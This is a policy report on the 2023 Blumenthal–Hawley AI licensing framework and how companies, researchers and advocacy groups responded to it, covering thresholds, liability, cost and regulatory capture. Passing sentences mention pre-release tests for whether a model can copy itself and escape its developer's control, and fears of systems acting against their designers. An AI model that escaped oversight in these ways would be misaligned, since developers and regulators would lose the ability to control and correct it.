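# How industry, civil society and AI safety advocates responded to the Blumenthal–Hawley AI framework

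## What the framework proposed in September 2023

The Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act is a one-page outline for a federal law on artificial intelligence. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published it in September 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wanted to require companies to hold a government license for the most capable AI models and for models used for sensitive purposes such as facial recognition. They also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue the companies. Companies, campaigners and researchers have argued about those ideas since, and Congress has not enacted the framework as a whole.

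Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. Both had been attorneys general of their states. The subcommittee had already held two hearings on AI that year, and Kang (2023) reported in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* that the senators drew their proposals from those hearings. The witnesses included the chief executives of two competing AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

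### Licenses and the oversight body

The text, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, has five parts. In the first, the senators called for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with this body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models for high-risk situations. The senators gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, as an example of the first and facial recognition as an example of the second. Because a model could be covered for its use as well as its general capabilities, even the developer of a fairly simple face-matching program would have to register.

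A developer would have to register information about its models and maintain four kinds of program: risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The senators named these without describing them. In ordinary usage, risk management means working out in advance what could go wrong and who will deal with it. Pre-deployment testing means checking a model before customers get it, data governance covers how a company obtains and handles its training data, and incident reporting obliges the company to tell the authorities when a system fails or hurts someone. None of the four requires a model to achieve a particular result, so on a strict reading a developer could satisfy the testing condition by running tests, whatever they found.

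The oversight body would have the power to audit companies seeking licenses. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators suggested that Congress consider giving state attorneys general concurrent authority, so that states could enforce the federal law without waiting for the federal government to act. The body would also monitor AI's development and its effects on the economy, including employment.

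Its staff would work under "strong conflict of interest rules". The senators said these were needed because of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, and the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry. Hawley had raised the concern about regulatory capture at the hearing in May, when he said that federal agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they are supposed to watch. The framework does not give details of the rules, such as how long an official would have to wait before taking a job at an AI company.

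### Liability, Section 230 and the right to sue

In the second part, the senators proposed holding AI companies accountable for harm through enforcement by the oversight body and private rights of action. A private right of action lets an injured person sue under a law directly. Many regulatory laws don't include one, so victims can only complain to an agency and hope it acts. The framework would have let people sue when a company's models breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other "cognizable harms", meaning harms a court can recognize and remedy.

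In May, Hawley had argued for a broad federal right to sue, open to class actions, as an alternative to a regulator. He asked the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He thought the threat of litigation would discipline companies in a way that an agency could not. Altman replied that he believed people could already sue under other laws, though he welcomed clearer ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wanted to keep lawsuits available but doubted that they would be fast enough, since a case can take a decade or more. He also pointed to harms that are hard to address through lawsuits, such as mass misinformation, where no single false item does much damage. The framework included both a regulator and a right to sue, which probably helped two senators with different instincts agree on it.

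The liability part also touches Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that protects online services from most liability for content supplied by others. At the May hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham compared these services to a company that owns a billboard. Someone slandered on the billboard can sue the speaker, but Congress decided that they could not also sue the company. Graham thought social media companies had abused this protection. He described a mother who reported to a platform that other users were bullying her child. The platform ignored her reports, the child died by suicide, and she could not sue.

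The billboard comparison fits chatbots poorly because they compose the words themselves. Marcus drew this distinction between reproducing and generating content at the hearing. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection and that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI, but Marcus also observed that the legal question was unsettled. The senators called for Congress to act, "including clarifying that Section 230 does not apply to A.I." The word "clarifying" suggests that they thought existing law already tended to support their position. But "A.I." covers more than chatbots. Social networks use AI to rank and recommend what their users post, and a literal reading of the phrase could strip protection from those systems too.

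Besides lawsuits, the senators wanted Congress to prohibit some harms outright. They listed sexually explicit deepfakes of real people made without consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

### Exports, transparency and consumers

In the third part, the senators wanted Congress to keep advanced AI models, and the chips and other equipment they depend on, away from certain countries by means such as sanctions and export controls. They named China and Russia, and included other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. At a hearing on September 12, four days after the announcement, Blumenthal noted that the Biden administration had already used existing powers in October 2022 to block sales of some high-performance chips to China. The framework would extend such limits to AI models. Blumenthal compared the approach to nuclear non-proliferation,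 in which the United States works with other countries on safety while withholding key technologies from its adversaries, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2025).

The transparency part would have developers disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users and to companies that build products on it. Independent researchers would get the data they need to evaluate how well a model performs. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes with an embedded signal that identifies them as artificial, or disclose them by some other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database for looking up models and reading about serious incidents.

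The last part, on consumers and children, applies to companies that deploy AI, whether or not they developed it. In "high-risk or consequential situations" they would have to install what the senators called safety brakes. For example, a company would have to tell people when AI was making decisions about them, especially adverse ones, and people would have a right to human review. Someone refused a loan by an automated system could ask for a person to reconsider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used the phrase differently at the September hearing, to mean an emergency stop. Consumers would also control how AI systems use their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face "strict limits", which the senators did not spell out.

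### What the text left undefined

The framework is one page long, and most of the detail it omits is the kind that legislative drafters add later. A few of the gaps matter more because they affect what readers think is being proposed.

The status of the oversight body is one of them. The senators called it "independent" in one place and "new" in another, but did not say whether it would be a separate agency, a commission or an office inside an existing department. Kang described it as an independent federal office. At the September hearing, Blumenthal said the entity could go by many names and mentioned that Connecticut had an Office of Artificial Intelligence. The framework also contains no budget or staffing plan, which is odd because Blumenthal had warned in May that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around" them unless the agencies had money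 and scientific expertise.

The framework also does not define "sophisticated" or "high-risk", and gives only GPT-4 as an example of the first and facial recognition as an example of the second. Altman had offered the subcommittee two ways to decide which models should need a license. The easier was to set a threshold for the computing power that goes into a model, and adjust it as methods became more efficient. The one he preferred, though he thought it harder, was to list dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents, and license any model that had them. The senators adopted neither. The GPT-4 example could cover any model as good as GPT-4, which more companies would be able to build every year, or only the best models of the day. Facial recognition is used both to unlock phones and to pick suspects out of crowds, and it is unclear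 whether both uses count as high-risk. The phrase "high-risk or consequential" in the consumer part may well cover more than "high-risk" does in the licensing part, but there is no way to tell.

The framework does not make clear whether "register" and "license" mean the same thing. The heading of the first part calls for a licensing regime, but the sentence beneath it requires companies to "register". A company with a duty to register can normally carry on once it has told the government what it is doing, whereas the government can refuse a license. Early readers interpreted the text differently. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), a law firm's summary, listed a duty to register. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described a rule that would restrict work on models like GPT-4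 to companies with licenses. WIRED's reading is the more natural one, since the text mentions "companies seeking licenses" and attaches conditions that an applicant could fail to meet. Still, the senators never wrote that the licensing body could turn an applicant down or take a license away, and they did not say whether a company would need the license before it built a model or only before it released one.

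### A blueprint, and what counts as a response to it

Blumenthal called the framework a blueprint. It was not a bill and had no legal text for a committee to amend or vote on. In *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, he said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship", had circulated the document to encourage comment and would not take offense at criticism. He hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, quoted a slightly more modest goal of having a "detailed legislative proposal" ready for Congress by then. The senators did not meet either goal by that date.

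Blumenthal had asked for comment, but many of the statements that people cite as reactions to the framework predate it. They come from a debate about licensing AI that was already months old when the framework appeared.

The debate had reached the Senate on May 16, 2023, when Altman testified to the same subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licenses. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. He wanted to exempt small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects from most of the licensing rules. Marcus also supported an agency but warned that heavy rules could keep small competitors out. Christina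 Montgomery of IBM said she did not think a new agency was needed and argued for regulating particular uses of AI through existing authorities. She was less firm on licenses and allowed that some tools might need one.

The framework differed a good deal from what Altman had proposed in May, although Blumenthal said he could tie its provisions to comments by Altman and other witnesses. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not want licensing for what models could do at the time. He had in mind models approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work. The senators' licensing proposal named GPT-4, a model already on the market. They added licenses for high-risk uses, which Altman had not asked for, and dropped his requirement that a model pass specific tests. The framework also included provisions on lawsuits, Section 230, export controls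 and children. A company that applauded Altman's proposal could reasonably have objected to much of the framework, and an opponent of the agency he proposed might have liked its disclosure rules.

Kang's article shows how easily the two kinds of statement can be confused. She wrote that the framework was "set to receive pushback from the tech industry", then noted that IBM and Google had argued against a new oversight office. Both points were fair, but the companies had taken that position before the framework came out, so it is good evidence of their views on a new regulator but not on the senators' text. Hawley's earlier outline could also cause confusion. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported in June that he was circulating five principles for AI legislation, and a comment from that summer on "Hawley's framework" would refer to those.

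In WIRED's report, Anna Lenhart, a doctoral researcher at the University of Maryland who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, responded directly to the senators' proposal. She found it "really refreshing" that they had acted instead of waiting for a commission to spend two years producing much the same list. But she said she got "a bit stuck on the licensing regime idea" because she could not see how one organization would gather the technical and legal knowledge to oversee AI in areas as different as self-driving cars, health care and housing.

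## Who should need a license, and for what

Microsoft and Nvidia gave senators their views on licensing at the hearing on September 12, 2023. Brad Smith spoke for Microsoft, which builds AI models and sells products that run on them. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, spoke for the leading maker of the chips used to train models. Both accepted that the government might license some AI, but they disagreed about whether it should license models themselves or only their uses. Much of the later argument about scope concerns the same question.

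### Microsoft and Nvidia

Smith supported the framework's two kinds of license, for advanced models and for high-risk uses, and an independent agency to oversee them. In the Senate Judiciary Committee record, he called licensing "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios and compared it to a driving license, saying developers should have to qualify before making a model available. He did not think licensing would be enough, and said no single agency or license could deal with every harm.

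Dally said that many uses of AI already fall under their sector's rules, and that services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing "when necessary". He judged risk by the harm a model's mistakes can cause. A model that determines a medical procedure can badly hurt a patient, while one that controls a building's temperature can waste some power and leave people uncomfortable. By this standard, the same model could presumably need a license in a hospital but not in an office block.

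Dally did not think that powerful models were dangerous in themselves. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality", arguing that a program only produces outputs, which do no harm unless someone connects them to something harmful. For critical applications, he would keep a person in the loop. Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true. Dally's argument depends on deployers choosing to keep a person in the loop, and he proposed no rule requiring it outside the licensed sectors. It also does little to address a user who reads the output and intends to do harm with it.

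Dally also objected on practical grounds. He argued that the parameters of even a very large model fit on a big USB drive, that people can train models in data centers anywhere, and that developers who can't build them in the United States will build them elsewhere. He thought regulators could effectively govern only use and deployment, and he denied that any country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. Larsen (2023), writing as executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group concerned with catastrophic risks, disagreed. He told a federal advisory committee that October that computing power is the hard-to-get ingredient, and he proposed a registry to track where advanced chips are and who owns them.

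They were probably each right about a different stage of a model's development. The first training run of a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which few organizations have, so licensing that run looks more practical than Dally allowed. But a finished model is easy to copy, and controlling the copies looks about as hard as he said.

### The case for existing law

The main business alternative to licensing was to rely on existing law and voluntary standards. The US Chamber of Commerce proposed this in two letters written before the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Quaadman (2023), writing for the Chamber to Blumenthal and Hawley about their May hearing, enclosed a report by a commission that had heard from 87 witnesses. The commission recommended applying existing law according to risk, then filling any gaps. In June the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote to two other senators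 in support of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Chamber wanted companies to adopt it, "in particular for low-risk uses of AI".

Neither letter mentions licensing, so they show what the Chamber preferred but not how it judged the senators' text. The Chamber asked the federal government to take the lead in developing guardrails, and its commission saw voluntary standards for lower-risk uses as a supplement to rules, so its position was milder than a claim that existing law is enough. A company could agree with all of this and still accept licenses for a few high-risk systems, which is roughly the position Dally took.

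While Smith and Dally were testifying, a Commerce subcommittee was holding its own AI hearing in another Senate building. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official record, lists submissions from two other critics of new regulation: testimony from Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, and a letter from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. The shared date is no reason to count either submission as a response to the framework, because that hearing was about transparency. Its chairman, Senator John Hickenlooper, talked in his opening statement about NIST's guide and about identifying AI-generated content, and did not mention licenses. Not all the trade groups at the hearing opposed new rules. Victoria Espinel of BSA, which represents business software companies, told the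 senators that Congress needed to set rules to protect consumers.

In response to colleagues who thought existing law was enough, Blumenthal said that nobody thinks laws on airline and drug safety make separate rules for cars and medical devices unnecessary. This is a fair argument for new rules but a weaker one for a single licensing body, because planes, drugs and cars have different regulators with different expertise.

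Anna Lenhart expressed doubt about the licensing idea in WIRED for the same reason. Smith proposed that the new agency handle frontier models and some of the riskiest applications, while every other agency learned to assess AI in its own field. He did not want to move drug approvals out of the Food and Drug Administration, for example, so that agency would need staff who understood AI. This answers much of Lenhart's objection, but some systems could fall under two agencies. A system that recommends cancer treatments is both a high-risk use of AI and a medical matter, and Smith did not explain whether its developer would need approval from one agency or both.

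### What the license would permit

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models at a given moment or every model above some fixed level of capability. Anyone drafting a bill would have to choose, and the framework's one example, GPT-4, fits either option.

Smith called who should need a license one of the critical questions and did not claim to have settled it. He said a model like GPT-4 can do 10,000 things well, is expensive to create, and is relatively easy to regulate because only a handful of such models exist. He contrasted it with a small open-source model that an academic might build with less data and fewer chips to do only four things well. If someone could use that model to create the next pandemic virus, he said, it would need safety controls too. He said Microsoft was trying to build controls into its data centers so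 that open-source models could run there without causing that kind of harm. He also warned against making a license so hard to get that only a few big companies could hold one. Critics used the same concern to argue against licensing itself.

Ossoff then asked who the "licensed entity" would be, and whether the license would be for training a model, selling access to it, or buying and using it. Smith thought the answer might vary, "but mostly I would say it should be a license to deploy". Ossoff asked whether Microsoft would need a license to put a GPT model into Office, or whether the model would need one before its developer could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter, and compared the developer to Boeing, which needs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify a new plane as safe before it can sell the plane to United Airlines. A future "GPT-12" would likewise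 need certification before release. The developer might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended, so that officials could follow the work as they would the building of a new airliner.

The comparison is useful, and Smith could have taken it further, since the FAA also certifies airlines, which resembles the separate license he wanted for high-risk applications. But an airliner has one main job and engineers broadly know what counts as failure, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many discovered only after release. Blumenthal cited the 737 MAX because other countries looked to the United States to approve its redesign after a crash. The FAA had also approved the original design, so the case also shows that a regulator can certify something unsafe.

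Ossoff's last question was how anyone could know who was loading a small, dangerous model, already in circulation, onto an offline device. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University and the third witness, said that there were limits to what a regulator could know, and that trying to track every step would require surveillance on an unprecedented scale. Smith hoped that like-minded governments would coordinate, and cited the rules that make banks identify their customers as an imperfect system that has still done a lot of good.

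### What the safety groups wanted

AI safety organizations responded in October 2023, and some wanted licensing to start much earlier than Smith did. Larsen proposed that a company should need a license before it could "develop or deploy" a new frontier model. The regulator would decide whether the company's planned safety and security measures were adequate for the risks it anticipated. The proposal probably starts this early because some dangers arise before release. Thieves can steal a model that its developer never meant to publish, and Larsen feared systems that would act against their designers' intentions. But before training, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so the regulator can judge only a plan.

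The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) urged Congress to pass the senators' proposals. The group welcomed licenses for models like GPT-4 but did not comment on those for facial recognition and other high-risk uses. It wanted numerical thresholds that the oversight body would adjust as algorithms became more efficient. It also wanted a fast-track form for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for autonomous transportation and fraud detection.

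The thresholds that the Center for AI Policy proposed varied a good deal over the years. When it announced its launch on the forum LessWrong in 2023, its draft criteria included a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. The group chose that figure because Llama 2, the best open-source model at the time, scored 68.9%, and it saw little point in restricting models weaker than one anyone could already use. Commenters objected that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%. They also objected that another criterion, training on more than a trillion tokens (the word fragments from which language models learn), would cover nearly every recent open model. The group dropped the token criterion. It defended a broad definition by arguing that the regulator would have authority over all these models but would restrict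 only some of them.

One commenter calculated that a licensing threshold based on training compute would have to fall as algorithms improve. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. If the number of operations needed for the same result halves every year, then after ten years a training run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what would have taken about 10^27 at the start, since 2^10 is roughly a thousand. A fixed limit therefore becomes less strict every year, but if the regulator keeps lowering it, the rules will cover smaller and smaller developers. The commenter expected the group's proposal to affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years.

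In April 2024 the group published a model bill that sorted AI systems into four tiers. A system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would start in the lowest tier, where developers have no duties. Developers in the next tier would register their training plans, test their systems monthly, and stop training and report if a system reached 80% on any of the specified benchmarks. A high-concern system would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. The bill would thus require permits for nearly everything Ossoff had listed when he asked what to license. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi read the bill clause by clause and found much to like, but worried that officials would have too much discretion and that a company might spend heavily on a system with no good way to predict whether they would approve its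 deployment.

The Center for AI Policy (2025) narrowed its proposal sharply a year later. The new bill exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow AI with limited applications. This time the group highlighted permits for deployment, as Smith had wanted, and developers would need an independent audit to get one.

*AI Licensing for a Better Future* is an open letter dated October 25, 2023, from Encode Justice, a youth movement, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The two groups wrote to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and seven other members of Congress to support a tiered licensing regime similar to the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. Their version would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models.

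The groups added a burden of proof, under which the regulator should not authorize an advanced system unless the developer can demonstrate that it is "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable", with potential benefits that outweigh its risks. This is a much higher bar than the framework's list of programs a developer must maintain, and it is hard to apply. As Hartzog told the senators, everyone can agree that AI should not be biased, but it is very difficult to find consensus on what that means. The groups' chosen model for the agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is also an odd fit, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and sell them without its prior approval.

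In its comments on the framework, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University accepted that the country might need a new agency to license AI, but thought policymakers had to define safety, responsibility and harm to license companies properly. It offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes measures to improve the government's visibility into frontier AI as ready to adopt, and requirements for security, assessments and risk management as less ready. Since the framework would make testing and risk management conditions of a license, it seems Congress could require registration sooner than full licensing.

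### Three products under these proposals

The three cases below show how the proposals would apply to particular products. Few of these people discussed all three, so most of what follows is inferred from their general positions.

A model like GPT-4 is the easiest case. The senators named it as one that would need a license, Smith would have an AI equivalent of the FAA certify it before release, and the safety groups would have put it under their strictest rules in 2023. Dally would probably have regulated the hospital or bank that used the model instead of the model itself. Under the Chamber's approach, only existing law and NIST's voluntary guide would have applied. But GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so a license requirement limited to frontier models would no longer cover a new model of the same ability. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill might not cover it either. Larsen had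 put the cost of a large training run in 2023 at $100 million, and a developer that had paid for one such run and little else would fall well below the bill's $1 billion exemption threshold.

Smith's small open-source model is a much harder case. It is not a "sophisticated general-purpose" model, so the framework would cover it only if a regulator classed it as high-risk. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would probably start it in the lowest tier, and the 2025 bill would exempt it for its low cost and perhaps its narrowness. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute limits as a starting point for finding models that need further scrutiny, but such limits would not flag this model. Looking at intended use doesn't solve the problem either. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute mentioned reports that AI intended for drug discovery could be repurposed to design tens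 of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. The developer of such a system could honestly describe its purpose as medical. Microsoft's controls would work only for people who ran the model in a data center that had them.

Supporters of licensing would treat a facial recognition product in different ways. The senators called it a high-risk use, and Smith would presumably agree, since his definition of high risk included effects on privacy and civil liberties. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute would want an independent evaluation for bias. Dally's test would distinguish a phone that fails to recognize its owner from a police system that identifies the wrong suspect. The Center for AI Policy, which focused on catastrophe, would probably have fast-tracked both. Hartzog told the senators that facial recognition was fundamentally dangerous and that they should prohibit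 it outright.

Some more recent proposals classify companies instead of models or uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers. A House bill described in *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, takes a similar approach. A developer enters the bill's "large" tier with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in qualifying spending. For the "very large" tier, the revenue and spending thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Regulators can check such figures more easily than they can decide what counts as sophisticated, but Smith's academic would fall far below both tiers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal center develop a definition that depends on dangerous capabilities and changes over time. This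 is close to the option Altman preferred in May 2023. Such a definition could cover the academic's model, but the regulator would first have to find out that the model existed.

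## Whether licensing would protect the public or the largest companies

The threshold for requiring a license determines which companies must pay for one. Critics of licensing argued that it would shield the largest AI companies from competition, because only large companies can afford to comply and they will influence the regulator that issues the licenses. Other critics worried more about how little a license might require than about who would get one.

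### What compliance would cost, and whom

The argument about cost is older than the framework. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, made it in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, published the week Altman testified in May 2023. In business, a moat is a barrier that protects a company from competitors. The group argued that compliance costs discourage entrepreneurs from entering an industry, which leaves it more concentrated. In its view, it was easy for Altman to ask for licenses because OpenAI was already established and had billions in support.

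Americans for Prosperity also predicted that startups would avoid growing past the size at which the rules began to apply. That objection applies to a law that exempts small companies, which Altman had suggested. The framework has no such exemption, so it would give companies less reason to stay small, but it could impose costs on them from the start. A small company would avoid the licensing requirement only if its models were neither "sophisticated" nor high-risk.

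Nobody could reliably estimate the cost of a license because the senators had not defined its conditions. But much of the cost would probably be fixed, and fixed costs weigh more on small companies. If testing, paperwork and audits cost $2 million, they would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run, but double the cost of a facial recognition product that took $2 million to develop. On these made-up numbers, the cost argument against licensing is much stronger for high-risk uses than for frontier models.

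Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the argument to the senators' licensing proposal. She said in Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, and that it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". She particularly feared that experts funded by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy would push for licensing and so help OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies with financial and personal links to it. Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had long been concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

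Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would have the opposite effect. He said they would impose costs specifically on companies that already have vast resources, giving an advantage to startups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems and would not have to comply. Politico reported that many AI experts disagreed, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-authored the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He thought any limit on who can work on "risky" AI would favor the companies already in the lead.

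Levine's reply applies to a startup that builds a product on another company's model, but not to one that wants to build a rival to GPT-4, which is the kind of competition Raji was concerned about. Levine was also defending rules for frontier models only. The framework would license high-risk uses as well, and many companies that sell facial recognition or hiring software have far less money than OpenAI.

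Not all the leading companies wanted licenses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", according to Politico. Raji had expected Anthropic to be one of two companies that would benefit, so the tweet is evidence against the idea that the whole frontier industry wanted licensing to shield it from competition. It doesn't weaken the capture argument, because Clark was making a version of it. Even Microsoft, which supported the framework, had warned the senators about licenses that only a few big companies could get.

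### Who would influence the regulator

Americans for Prosperity worried that licensing would give the government influence over the companies. It called licensing a backhanded way to license speech, and asked whether officials would grant a license to a product like TUSK, a conservative search engine with a chatbot called GIPPR. The senators' conditions concern safety programs, not political content, but to answer this objection, a bill would need to list the grounds for refusing a license.

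The more familiar worry is that companies would come to control the regulator. The conflict of interest rules in the text from Senator Blumenthal's office could stop officials from ruling on a company whose shares they own, or from negotiating a job with a company they are auditing. The rules would not limit lobbying of Congress, which would write the law and set the regulator's budget. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023).

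Conflict-of-interest rules also don't give an agency expertise, and strict ones may make experts harder to hire. An agency that turns away people from AI companies has fewer candidates who understand frontier models, and may end up relying on the companies to explain their own test results. Hartzog, the law professor at the September hearing, recommended that the government put experts in every office that deals with AI and give the Federal Trade Commission more staff and money. These measures would do at least as much to prevent regulatory capture as the conflict-of-interest rules, but the framework doesn't include a budget.

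Americans for Prosperity preferred to let existing agencies enforce existing laws. It cited a joint statement from April 2023 in which four federal agencies, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, said they would apply their laws to AI companies. Companies can lobby those agencies too, so this approach only partly avoids the problem of regulatory capture. But a captured licensing agency can do more damage than one that only enforces the law, because it can keep rivals out of the market as well as go easy on the big companies.

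### The fellow in Blumenthal's office

Politico's main finding was that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of technology fellows in Senate offices and federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, was placing the fellows. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. One fellow worked on AI in Blumenthal's office and, according to his biography on Horizon's website, had come there directly from OpenAI.

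A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for fellows in this way, and other organizations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, do the same. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still considered the arrangement a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not draft legislation or brief lawmakers on subjects in which their funders have a stake. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and a senior Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board. Levine said the grant was for safety work and bought no equity, and that the board member had no financial interest in Anthropic.

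Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping to develop the licensing plan, but said that the senator makes "his own, independent decisions on policy" and puts consumers' interests ahead of industry's. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, said that the program did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. But Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though they did not need to hold any particular worldview.

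So a person with recent ties to OpenAI was in a position to influence the framework. Politico did not show that he wrote any of it or was in the office when the senators chose licensing. Lazzaro repeated the finding in Fortune a few days later but added no evidence.

Altman's public testimony is a simpler explanation for the licensing proposal than hidden influence. He had asked for licenses in front of both senators, and Blumenthal later linked the framework to that testimony. The concern about self-interest remains, because Altman ran a company that might benefit. But several of the senators' choices look unlike what OpenAI would have asked for. They named its existing product as one that would need a license, and wanted to make AI companies easier to sue.

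Like Altman, Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the think tank RAND, proposed licensing that spring. In April 2023 he circulated a detailed plan, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and said the money did not influence its recommendations. By Alstott's account, the idea was circulating in Congress before the May hearing, but Politico did not identify the staffers, so it is unclear whether any of them worked for Blumenthal or Hawley.

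Raji and Venkatasubramanian were also concerned that talk of extinction would distract from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Venkatasubramanian said there was a sense in Washington that advocates would get "one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, which supported licensing, called this a false choice and argued that effective rules now could limit both present harms and future catastrophes. The framework supports their argument better than a license for frontier models alone would, since it also covers civil rights, privacy and deepfakes. But Venkatasubramanian was concerned about which protections would survive when time ran short, and the framework is too broad an outline to show that.

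### Hartzog's half measures

Hartzog did not object to licensing itself. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), he described it as a way to make institutions prove they are trustworthy before they enter a market. At present the public bears the risk of a dangerous system until someone shows that it is harmful, whereas a license would require the company to justify the system first. He also thought that a new federal agency could coordinate protections across different areas of law.

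Hartzog objected to what he called half measures, such as audits, assessments and certifications, which he considered necessary but not sufficient. He argued that they could let lawmakers think they had done enough while leaving alone the business model that causes the harm. He based this on privacy law, where he said 25 years of relying on procedure had been "a spectacular failure". Companies had turned the requirements into box-checking and kept collecting data.

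Hartzog applied the idea to most of the popular proposals of the time. Transparency can reveal that a system treats people unfairly without giving them any power to stop it. Ethical principles are easy to announce, and companies tend to promise to avoid practices they never engaged in. Correcting bias is worthwhile, but a surveillance system that recognizes every group equally well may be more dangerous than a faulty one, because it is more useful to whoever wants to abuse it. Hartzog was just as doubtful about giving people control over their data, because companies design the choices and can wear people down until they click "I agree". He wanted lawmakers to protect consumers regardless of what consumers choose.

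Much of the framework fits this description, including its rules on disclosure, watermarks and control over personal data. The conditions for a license are procedural too. Hartzog supported licensing in principle, but the license could itself become a half measure if a bill left those conditions unchanged. The criticism applies more strongly to a 2026 draft House bill, which relies entirely on private audits after training and gives no federal agency a veto over a model's release, according to *A view from DC* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

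Hartzog wanted Congress to start by banning emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring (rating people on their behavior and treating them accordingly), fully automated hiring and firing, and unconstrained facial recognition. The framework would prohibit a few harms, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, but it would license facial recognition. Hartzog thought lawmakers should decide whether a technology should exist before they consider licensing it.

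For systems that remain legal, Hartzog proposed duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that companies could not contract out of, like those the law has long imposed on lawyers, trustees and others in positions of trust. A duty of loyalty would prohibit a company from using its position to benefit itself at the expense of the people who depend on it. If a company designed a companion chatbot to steer lonely users toward paid features, a disclosure rule would let it continue after announcing the practice, but a duty of loyalty would presumably require it to stop. The framework contains no similar duties, which is probably the largest gap between it and what he wanted.

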